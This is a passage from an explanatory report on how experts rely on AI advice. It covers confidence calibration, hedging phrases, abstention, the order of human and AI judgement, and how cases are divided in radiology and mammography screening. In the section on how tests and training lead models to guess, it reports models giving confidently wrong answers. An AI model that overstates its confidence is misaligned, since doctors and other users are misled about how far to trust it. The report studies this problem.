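An average error of ten points in either direction thus removed around 40% of the gain. Inflated scores raised the researchers' measure of misuse (following wrong advice) by 13 points, and scores that were too low raised their measure of disuse (rejecting right advice) by 10 points. Only about a quarter of the people with miscalibrated scores noticed whether the scores were too high or too low.

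In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 other people whether the AI's scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on practice questions. This time, about three-quarters recognised the miscalibration. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly. They doubted the AI's answers as well as its scores, although it was still right 70% of the time. A developer who knows that the scores are ten points too high would do better to correct them than to warn people.

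People can learn to correct an AI's confidence scores themselves if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour was most common, with its confidence in that claim. Participants had to say whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's scores meant. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the result after each of the 50 rounds.

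| AI's confidence scale | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to accept its advice only when it reported more than 75% confidence, and most participants learned something close to that. In the reversed version, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence, and 44% of participants never learned this pattern.

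Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a log-odds formula:

log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

In this formula, b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its score. (These are not the weights in the earlier formula for combining evidence.) On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they read a score of 50% as about 65% and a score of 10% as about 29%. After each round, they adjusted both numbers in proportion to how surprising the result was. People who mastered the reversed scale ended with a negative w, while the others ended with a w near zero, meaning they were ignoring the score.

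These participants did better than the people in the city experiment partly because their task was simpler. They had no useful opinion of their own to fall back on when the AI was overconfident. They also got 50 clear results in about nine minutes. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and may never find out about patients who don't return.

### Doubt in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words rather than percentages. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When those answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed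 some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

A phrase carries less information than a number because readers interpret it differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated for the confidence they expressed, from 0 to 100:

| How the sentence was worded | Average rating | Range |
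|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm..." | 35 | 25–45 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been..." | 55 | 45–65 |
| "The general consensus is..." | 70 | 60–80 |
| A plain statement with no hedge | 78 | 70–85 |
| "I'm positive that..." | 90 | 85–95 |

If a treatment makes sense above 50%, two doctors could read the second phrase and reasonably make opposite decisions. These readers take a model's answer with no hedges to be roughly 78% certain, even if the answer is only a guess.

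How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When the events were equally common, they took it to mean a higher probability for the more serious one. This could lead a doctor to allow for a disease's rarity more than once. Suppose a chatbot has already taken the rarity into account when it calls the disease "likely". The doctor might take "likely" to mean a lower probability than usual because the disease is rare, and then lower the estimate again for the same reason.

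Developers can at least make a model's phrases match its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that links ranges of confidence to hedges, based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. The average reader then interprets the hedges about right, but individual readers will still differ. An expert who needs to know whether the probability passes a threshold for action can ask the chatbot for a number, although that number may be miscalibrated too.

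### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The 2025 versions say models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, taking the stakes into account. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should acknowledge when they don't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than they have.

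Both companies thus ask for roughly what an expert needs, but training and testing can lead models to guess instead. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and developers who compete on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

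In a 2026 radiology test, a confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Over 200 cases, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 AI models scored 758. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

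This shows that the models' combination of accuracy and confidence was worse than the radiologists', but the score doesn't separate the two. It also may not reward confidence that matches the chance of being right. Suppose that a right answer gains points in proportion to stated confidence, up to ten per case, and a wrong answer loses as many. A model with a 60% chance of being right would gain an average of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 points by stating 60% confidence, but 2 points by stating full confidence. A penalty based on the square of the gap between stated confidence and the outcome would make 60% the best choice.

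Models can also settle on an answer too early. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports on a study published in April in which language models were generally good at the final diagnosis but worse at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses while the evidence was incomplete. A doctor who consults a model at that stage may get one confident answer when several diagnoses are still plausible.

Readers of medical images have followed both correct and incorrect suggestions from a language model. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes one case in which four of five readers accepted an incorrect suggestion. In another, three of five began with a wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after the model identified a fungal infection and explained which signs supported it.

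### Testing a recommendation that has no correct answer

Calibration requires a record of right and wrong answers, but many recommendations never turn out to be simply right or wrong. If a model advises a manager to hire one candidate over another, nobody will learn how the rejected one would have performed. Vardi and Sedoc propose a "reliance certificate" for such cases. It records whether the recommendation changes when the question is changed in various ways, instead of asking the model how sure it is.

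Suppose the question is which of two training courses is better for managers. The certificate applies four tests in order, and the first one that the recommendation fails determines the category:

| Test | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | Ten more answers to the original question | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | List the courses in the opposite order | No warrant |
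| Narrow the situation | Ask about human resources managers | Conditional warrant |
| Widen or shift the situation | Ask about all employees | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tests gets the label "strong warrant". In the researchers' version, the tests take about 30 queries beyond the original question. The user reads only one label, and can look at the details if the recommendation changed.

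Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 everyday and professional choices with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got "no warrant" on 25 questions, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B's got it on 81. Domain experts assigned 40 further questions to categories in advance, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched them on 60%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The certificate also identified cases in which a model's stated confidence was a poor guide. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their recommendation when the question was repeated or reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian was more useful to learn, but gave the same recommendation every time.

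These questions had no correct answers, so the researchers compared the categories with how much people agreed with one another. About 21 online participants answered each question without seeing the models' answers. Stronger warrant was associated with more human agreement for all seven models, and clearly so for six, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. For five of the seven, the category helped predict agreement even after accounting for the model's stated confidence.

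But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every version of the question and still receive "strong warrant". The certificate is therefore better at exposing weak recommendations than at confirming good ones. Vardi and Sedoc point out that testing too few variations can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. They did not test whether people who see a certificate make better decisions.

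"Conditional warrant" may be the most useful category for an expert. Suppose a model recommends one drug over another for a disease but reverses the recommendation for patients with poor kidney function. A doctor who learns this knows to check the patient's kidney function before following the recommendation, which they could not have learned from an 80% confidence score. They may already have the result.

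### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

A system can abstain, withholding advice on some cases under a policy the user knows, instead of displaying its uncertainty. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for abstention in medical imaging because doctors have to verify every suggestion, and a confident wrong one takes extra effort to rule out. In its example, a model rates its own confidence from 1 to 10 and shows only recommendations rated 6 or higher.

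*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested abstention in an experiment where 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated hospital patients. The clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. When the system hid those predictions and indicated that it was abstaining, they were right 64% of the time. The first two figures are uncertain by about ten points either way, but abstention appears to have prevented most of the loss in accuracy.

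However, the clinicians made different mistakes than they did without AI. When they knew that the AI was abstaining, they missed more diagnoses and more often failed to treat. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find, as the breast-screening readers apparently did with unmarked images. If a system abstains because a case is ambiguous, clinicians have reason to look harder, and the message should make that clear.

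Abstention also can't remove errors that the model makes with high confidence. In the invented example of the 1,000 scans, an 80% threshold would still let through the 18 wrong answers about children. A developer could add a rule that the system never advises on children, but only after someone noticed the problem.

### Withholding good advice at random

People might use advice better if they got less of it, because even advice that is always right takes effort to evaluate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with an online experiment on personal finance, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 600 US participants and analysed the 455 who passed checks such as a question about the instructions.

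Each participant made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing retirement savings. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

The researchers told a random half of participants that the AI would advise on every question, and the rest that it would advise only when its recommendation would be highly valuable. In fact, they withheld its advice on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, and participants saw only "No advice available." All the advice shown was correct. On the last two questions, everyone received a recommendation for a good option other than the one they had chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

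The "experts" in this study were the 30% of participants (115 people) who rated themselves highest on three statements about their skill with money, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment". The table calls them the confident group.

| | Confident, always advised | Confident, advice sometimes withheld | Others, always advised | Others, advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
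| Final answer good, questions 3–6 | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Recommendation accepted, questions 7–8 | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| First answer good, questions 7–8 | 65% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Final answer good, questions 7–8 | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

Withholding advice raised later acceptance by 15 points in the confident group and lowered it by five points among the others. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, but the fall among the others could have been due to chance.

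In the confident group, withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often people accepted it. On questions they had first answered wrongly, the two halves of the group accepted advice at similar rates at the start (57% and 61%). Later, acceptance fell to 41% among those who always got advice and was 67% among those who sometimes didn't. The difference appeared only after the first withheld recommendation, which suggests that the favourable description of the AI was not enough to cause it.

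Accuracy rose less than acceptance did, partly because many of the extra switches were from one good option to another. On the last two questions, advice raised the confident group's share of good answers by 13 points when the AI always advised and by 16 when it sometimes didn't. Their final answers were nine points better when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but most of that gap was already there in their first answers. Withholding also did harm on the earlier questions, where the missing advice would have been right, and the less confident group lost nine points. A real system that withheld mainly bad or useless advice would avoid much of this loss.

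### Is effort the reason?

Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people tire of deciding whether to trust recommendations that conflict with their own judgement. After the trial, participants rated how demanding it had been to understand the AI and decide when to rely on it. Withholding some advice lowered confident participants' average rating from 2.64 to 2.14 out of 5 but left the others' unchanged at 2.81. Perhaps the others found the financial questions themselves hard, so missing recommendations gave them no relief.

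Effort probably explains only part of the effect. The researchers estimate that the reduction in effort raised the confident group's acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, about a sixth of the total. They found almost no remaining effect of withholding, but this doesn't show that effort explains everything, because their calculation assumed that the remaining effect was the same for both groups. If it was positive for confident people and negative for the others, the two could cancel out in the average. The effort ratings also came after the decisions, so people who had accepted the advice may have remembered it as easier to use.

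The always-advised group differed in more than the amount of advice. Where the AI withheld two recommendations from the other group, it recommended an alternative good option to this one, even to people who had already chosen a good option. The AI therefore disagreed with these people about three times in the first six questions, compared with once in the other group. Some may have stopped listening because the AI kept suggesting changes that brought no benefit. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people became less receptive when the AI disagreed with them more often, but they could check this in only 55 confident participants.

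How good people thought they were predicted how they responded to withheld advice, but their actual accuracy on the earlier questions did not. Other research also links self-confidence to reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point rise in people's initial confidence reduced their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by 42%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to under-rely on AI.

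Wolczynski and colleagues expect similar results among professionals, who are usually confident in their own field. That is plausible, since clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them. But the experiment lasted about 15 minutes, nobody's money was at stake in the choices, and the participants were people with trading accounts, not specialists such as radiologists. A hospital also couldn't withhold sound advice at random while telling its doctors that the system gives advice only when it is valuable. It could instead remove repeated or trivial recommendations for a random half of its doctors, then compare how often each half followed right and wrong advice among the recommendations both still received.

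## Trials of the order of work and of dividing cases between expert and AI

A hospital can change how its doctors use AI advice without changing the advice. It can have them commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, or let the AI decide some cases alone so that no doctor has to weigh its advice in those cases.

### Judging first or seeing the advice first

A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's result forms an independent opinion, so agreement between the two is some evidence that they are right. A radiologist who sees the AI's result first may notice mainly what supports it. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer anchoring. But people can also anchor on their own answers, and someone who has written down a diagnosis may defend it against good advice. Judging first could therefore reduce over-reliance on the AI but increase under-reliance.

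Some doctors recommend this order anyway. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of an AI tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The tool helped expert radiologists find both but also raised false alarms. The Duke team advised radiologists to read each scan carefully before consulting the tool.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants answered nutrition questions with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

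Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the order of work with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They were not slower overall. The order seems to have changed how willing they were to defer without changing how well they recognised bad advice.

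### Doctors who saw a chatbot's diagnosis before or after their own

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The AI gave its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's and criticised both. Graders scored the diagnoses the doctors considered, the evidence they cited, their final diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

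| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% | not reported |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

The differences in score and time between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI was more accurate than the doctors, so deferring to it more would tend to raise their scores. Anchoring on a weaker AI's answer could lower them.

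The trial did not measure separately how doctors responded to right and wrong suggestions. The closest it came was comparing the answers that doctors in the second row gave before and after seeing the AI's answers. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of these changes may have come from the doctors looking at the case again.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it seemed. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, though the AI had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had seen them and in 3% when it hadn't. A doctor could therefore mistake the AI's repetition of their own answer for confirmation. A developer could prevent this by having the AI diagnose the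 case before it receives the doctor's answer, then hiding the result until the doctor has finished.

The gains were much larger than in the 2024 trial, which used the same cases and in which access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by only two points. Everett and colleagues credit the design of the new system. But doctors in the new trial were supposed to paste in the whole case, so nearly all of them received a diagnosis, whereas doctors in the earlier trial had to think of their own questions. The doctors in the new trial were also more used to chatbots. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024.

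### Training and feedback

Training might improve experts' use of advice whatever the order of work. A trial to test this needs an untrained group, which the Pakistan trial of doctors trained in using AI lacked. It also needs to count responses to right and wrong advice separately, because a course that only made doctors more suspicious could look successful if judged on wrong advice alone.

There is more evidence on outcome feedback, though much of it comes from lay people. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, online participants judged whether 30 or 40 statements were true. For each one, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, could search the web, and learned the correct answer afterwards. They became faster with practice, but their accuracy hardly improved.

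The quiz players, by contrast, had become much better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed. One possible reason for the difference is that a probability is harder to learn from than a plain answer. If an AI gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and it turns out to be false, that is only weak evidence against the AI. A person would need to see dozens of statements rated near 70% to find out whether the figure was reliable, and these participants saw only a few.

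The participants were also overconfident in their own judgment. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' use of the AI's probabilities would have added only 0.1. On the scale of weights used earlier, the participants gave about 0.8 to the AI's evidence and 1.6 to their own, whereas the radiologists gave far less than 1 to the AI's and slightly less than 1 to their own. A course that helped one group might therefore do little for the other.

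Moehring told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that training people to reason about such probabilities is "a hard task". An alternative is to train the AI to focus on information that people overlook. Its evidence would then overlap less with the expert's, so an expert who ignored the overlap would make smaller mistakes.

### Choosing who decides each case

Experts can also avoid errors in combining evidence by doing it less often. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue for separating the roles of radiologists and AI. In one arrangement, the AI compiles the patient's background and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist goes first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

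The third arrangement needs a rule for assigning cases, which is what delegation means here. A simple version has four steps:

1. Group past cases by the AI's confidence.
2. For each group, estimate the error rate of the AI alone, the expert alone and the expert with the AI.
3. Multiply each error rate by the cost of an error, and add the cost of the expert's time.
4. Give each group to whichever option has the lowest total.

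In this example with invented numbers, an error costs $500 and a radiologist's reading costs $10, or $11 with the AI because it takes slightly longer. Each cell shows the error rate and the total cost per scan, with the cheapest option in bold.

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | **1%, $5** | 3%, $25 | 0.8%, $15 |
| Medium | 250 | 10%, $50 | 7%, $45 | **5%, $36** |
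| Low | 150 | 35%, $175 | **14%, $80** | 16%, $91 |

Under this rule, the 1,000 scans cost $24,000 in total, with about 40 errors, compared with $31,650 and about 41 errors if a radiologist read every scan with the AI. Most of the saving comes from the 600 scans that no radiologist reads, though a radiologist with the AI would make slightly fewer errors on those scans than the AI alone.

The best assignment depends on the cost of errors and of radiologists' time. If an error cost more than $5,500, a radiologist should also read the high-confidence scans with the AI. If a staff shortage tripled the cost of radiologists' time, the AI should read the medium-confidence scans alone. A real hospital would also count missed cases and false alarms separately, since they rarely do equal harm.

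Skipping the second step and giving experts the cases on which the AI is unsure can lower accuracy, because those cases may be even harder for the expert than for the AI. Suppose an AI is confident on half of the cases and is right on 95% of those and 60% of the rest, while an expert is right on 100% of the first half and 50% of the second. The AI alone is right on 77.5% of all cases and the expert alone on 75%. If the expert takes only the half on which the AI is unsure, overall accuracy is 72.5%, which is worse than either alone.

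*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version of this. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated predictions into a yes-or-no answer will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. A hospital can still gain from dividing cases, but it needs evidence about how its own experts and AI perform on them.

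### One curve that predicts many rules

Testing every possible rule would take many experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a shortcut they call a sufficient-statistic approach. They measured how often people classify a statement correctly at each probability the AI might display. If accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, this curve is enough to predict the result of any rule that assigns cases and decides what people see.

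The estimated curve is based on data from 1,501 participants. They did better than the AI would have done alone when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was outside that range. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only have guessed. The best rule is therefore to let people decide the cases within that range and let the AI decide the rest.

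The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants. The table also includes the AI working alone. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Nothing | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People | No AI advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
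| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No advice on the individual statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the curve's predictions. The largest error was for people without advice, who did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for people.

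Dividing the statements between people and the AI raised accuracy and more than halved the time people spent. Once the statements were divided, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points to accuracy, which could be chance. Both the people and the AI contributed, but almost none of the benefit came from them working on the same statement.

The curve can also predict what happens when the AI improves, assuming people respond to a new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The best division would give people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o, and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, the predicted accuracy is only 83.0%, so requiring a person to approve everything would lower accuracy by more than three points.

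### The radiologists' data again

Fact-checkers recruited online may not behave like specialists, but a similar analysis is possible with data from the original radiology experiment. Agarwal and colleagues had concluded from that experiment that few cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's output.

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the readings of 159 of the radiologists. They trained a model on 259 X-rays to predict how the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI would perform on a given image. Their rule uses these predictions to pick the option with the lowest sum of expected error and the cost of the radiologist's time. If that cost changes, a hospital can recalculate the choices without training a new model.

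The table shows the average error on the other 65 X-rays when the radiologist's time is treated as free. Error is again the gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the specialists' verdict.

| | AI alone | Radiologist with AI | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 30.3 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| Abnormalities of the heart and central chest | 23.2 | 25.7 | 23.2 |

When the rule gave no weight to radiologists' time, it involved a radiologist in 94% of the readings for airspace opacity and 79% of those for the heart and central chest. When it gave the time for one reading the same weight as two points of error, these shares fell to 54% and 2%. At ten points, the AI decided every case.

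Gao and colleagues compared their learned rule with the best single arrangement for both conditions. When radiologists' time was not counted, that arrangement was a radiologist with the AI, and the rule reduced average error by 2.5 points. A hospital could get about half of that reduction by giving airspace opacity to a radiologist with the AI and the other condition to the AI alone. That simple split has an average error of 23.1, compared with 21.9 for the learned rule, and a difference that small on 65 X-rays could easily be due to chance.

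The results for airspace opacity are more favorable to radiologists using the AI than the original conclusion was. This may be partly because Gao and colleagues scored the stated probabilities, whereas the original calculation accounted for the harm of missed diagnoses.

### Breast screening by AI score

Breast screening is well suited to delegating cases to AI, because fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and many European programmes pay two radiologists to read every scan. Programmes in several countries have tried different ways of dividing the work.

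The Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women used the AI's score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read scans scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings. ScienceBlog reports that the number of readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248.

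*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. The 12% difference could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, though AusDoc's headline treats it as a real reduction. There is stronger evidence that screening caught a larger share of cancers with AI (80.5%, compared with 73.8% without it), with no increase in false alarms. The trial can't show how much of this came from routing the scans and how much from the AI's help in reading them.

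In a German mammography programme, radiologists judged first when the AI rated a scan highly suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist who used the AI. The system labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious scan, an alert prompted them to look again.

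Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and didn't call more women back for further tests. But radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, so the study wasn't randomised. The second radiologist might also have caught some of the 204 cancers.

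The "normal" label may have done some harm. Among women whose scans the AI rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the other group, where nobody saw the label. At the second group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Radiologists who saw the label may have looked less carefully, like the British readers who missed cancers on unmarked scans. But the difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and radiologists may have used the AI more often for women at lower risk. Even if the label did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts probably helped them find many more.

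At the measured average of 39 seconds per scan, a single reading of all 154,891 scans that the AI considered normal takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Reading these scans also led to 1,885 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI and recalled 15% fewer women.

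*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial, tested this kind of automation on 31,301 women. The AI cleared low-risk scans alone, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every scan also had two readings without AI, so no woman depended on the AI's decision. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit.

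The increase in recalls shows that a rule can save radiologists' time but create other burdens, because every recalled woman needs further tests. The four-step method would count those burdens, but some researchers choose thresholds in other ways. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation in which researchers set the threshold so that the AI would clear about half of all scans.

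The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* used the AI only to add a check. Two or three radiologists first reached a decision without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, a panel of senior readers reviewed her case with the suspicious areas marked. This keeps the first opinions independent and means only the panel has to weigh the AI's advice, but it adds work.

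### Objections to cases that no person sees

An AI that decides alone can't use context it never received. This matters less in screening, where most women have no symptoms, than in an emergency department, where a cough or a recent fall can change the meaning of an X-ray. A hospital can build some context into the rule for dividing cases, for example by sending every woman who reports a lump to a radiologist regardless of the AI's score. That works only for facts that someone has anticipated and that staff record.

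Experts may also lose skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI. In procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole fall. Delegation could make this worse by giving experts less practice, especially with normal cases. It could also help, since experts would still handle the hardest cases themselves, some of them without advice. Regular unaided sessions would preserve some practice but use up part of the time saved.

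Leaving scans to AI alone also raises the question of who is responsible if a scan that nobody read shows a cancer. Gommers told ScienceBlog that the Swedish trial does "not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", and at least one person read every scan in it. Responsibility could rest with the hospital that chose the threshold, as it does for other screening policies. Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies could certify AI systems for clinical use, which would give a hospital an outside standard to meet. A radiologist's signature also guarantees less than it seems to. In the German study, half of the readings of scans labelled normal took 16 seconds or less. Still, those readings found 20 cancers.

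The most practical objection is that a rule based on last year's scans can fail when the cases change, for example when a clinic buys a new scanner or begins to invite younger women. Gao and colleagues' method adapts to new costs but assumes that the mix of cases stays the same. In the invented example, if the other figures didn't change, the AI would remain the cheapest choice for high-confidence scans until its error rate on them rose from 1% to 3%, and the hospital would need to notice that rise.

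Checking a random sample of the cleared scans is a poor safeguard when errors are rare. If radiologists in the German programme had read only 5% of the scans labelled normal, they would have expected to find about one cancer, so even a doubling of the AI's misses could have gone unnoticed. Interval cancers give a better count, but they can take two years to appear. A programme can get an earlier warning by tracking the AI's scores. If the share of scans the AI labels normal suddenly rises, something about the women, the scanners or the software has probably changed, and radiologists can go back to reading every scan until someone finds the cause.
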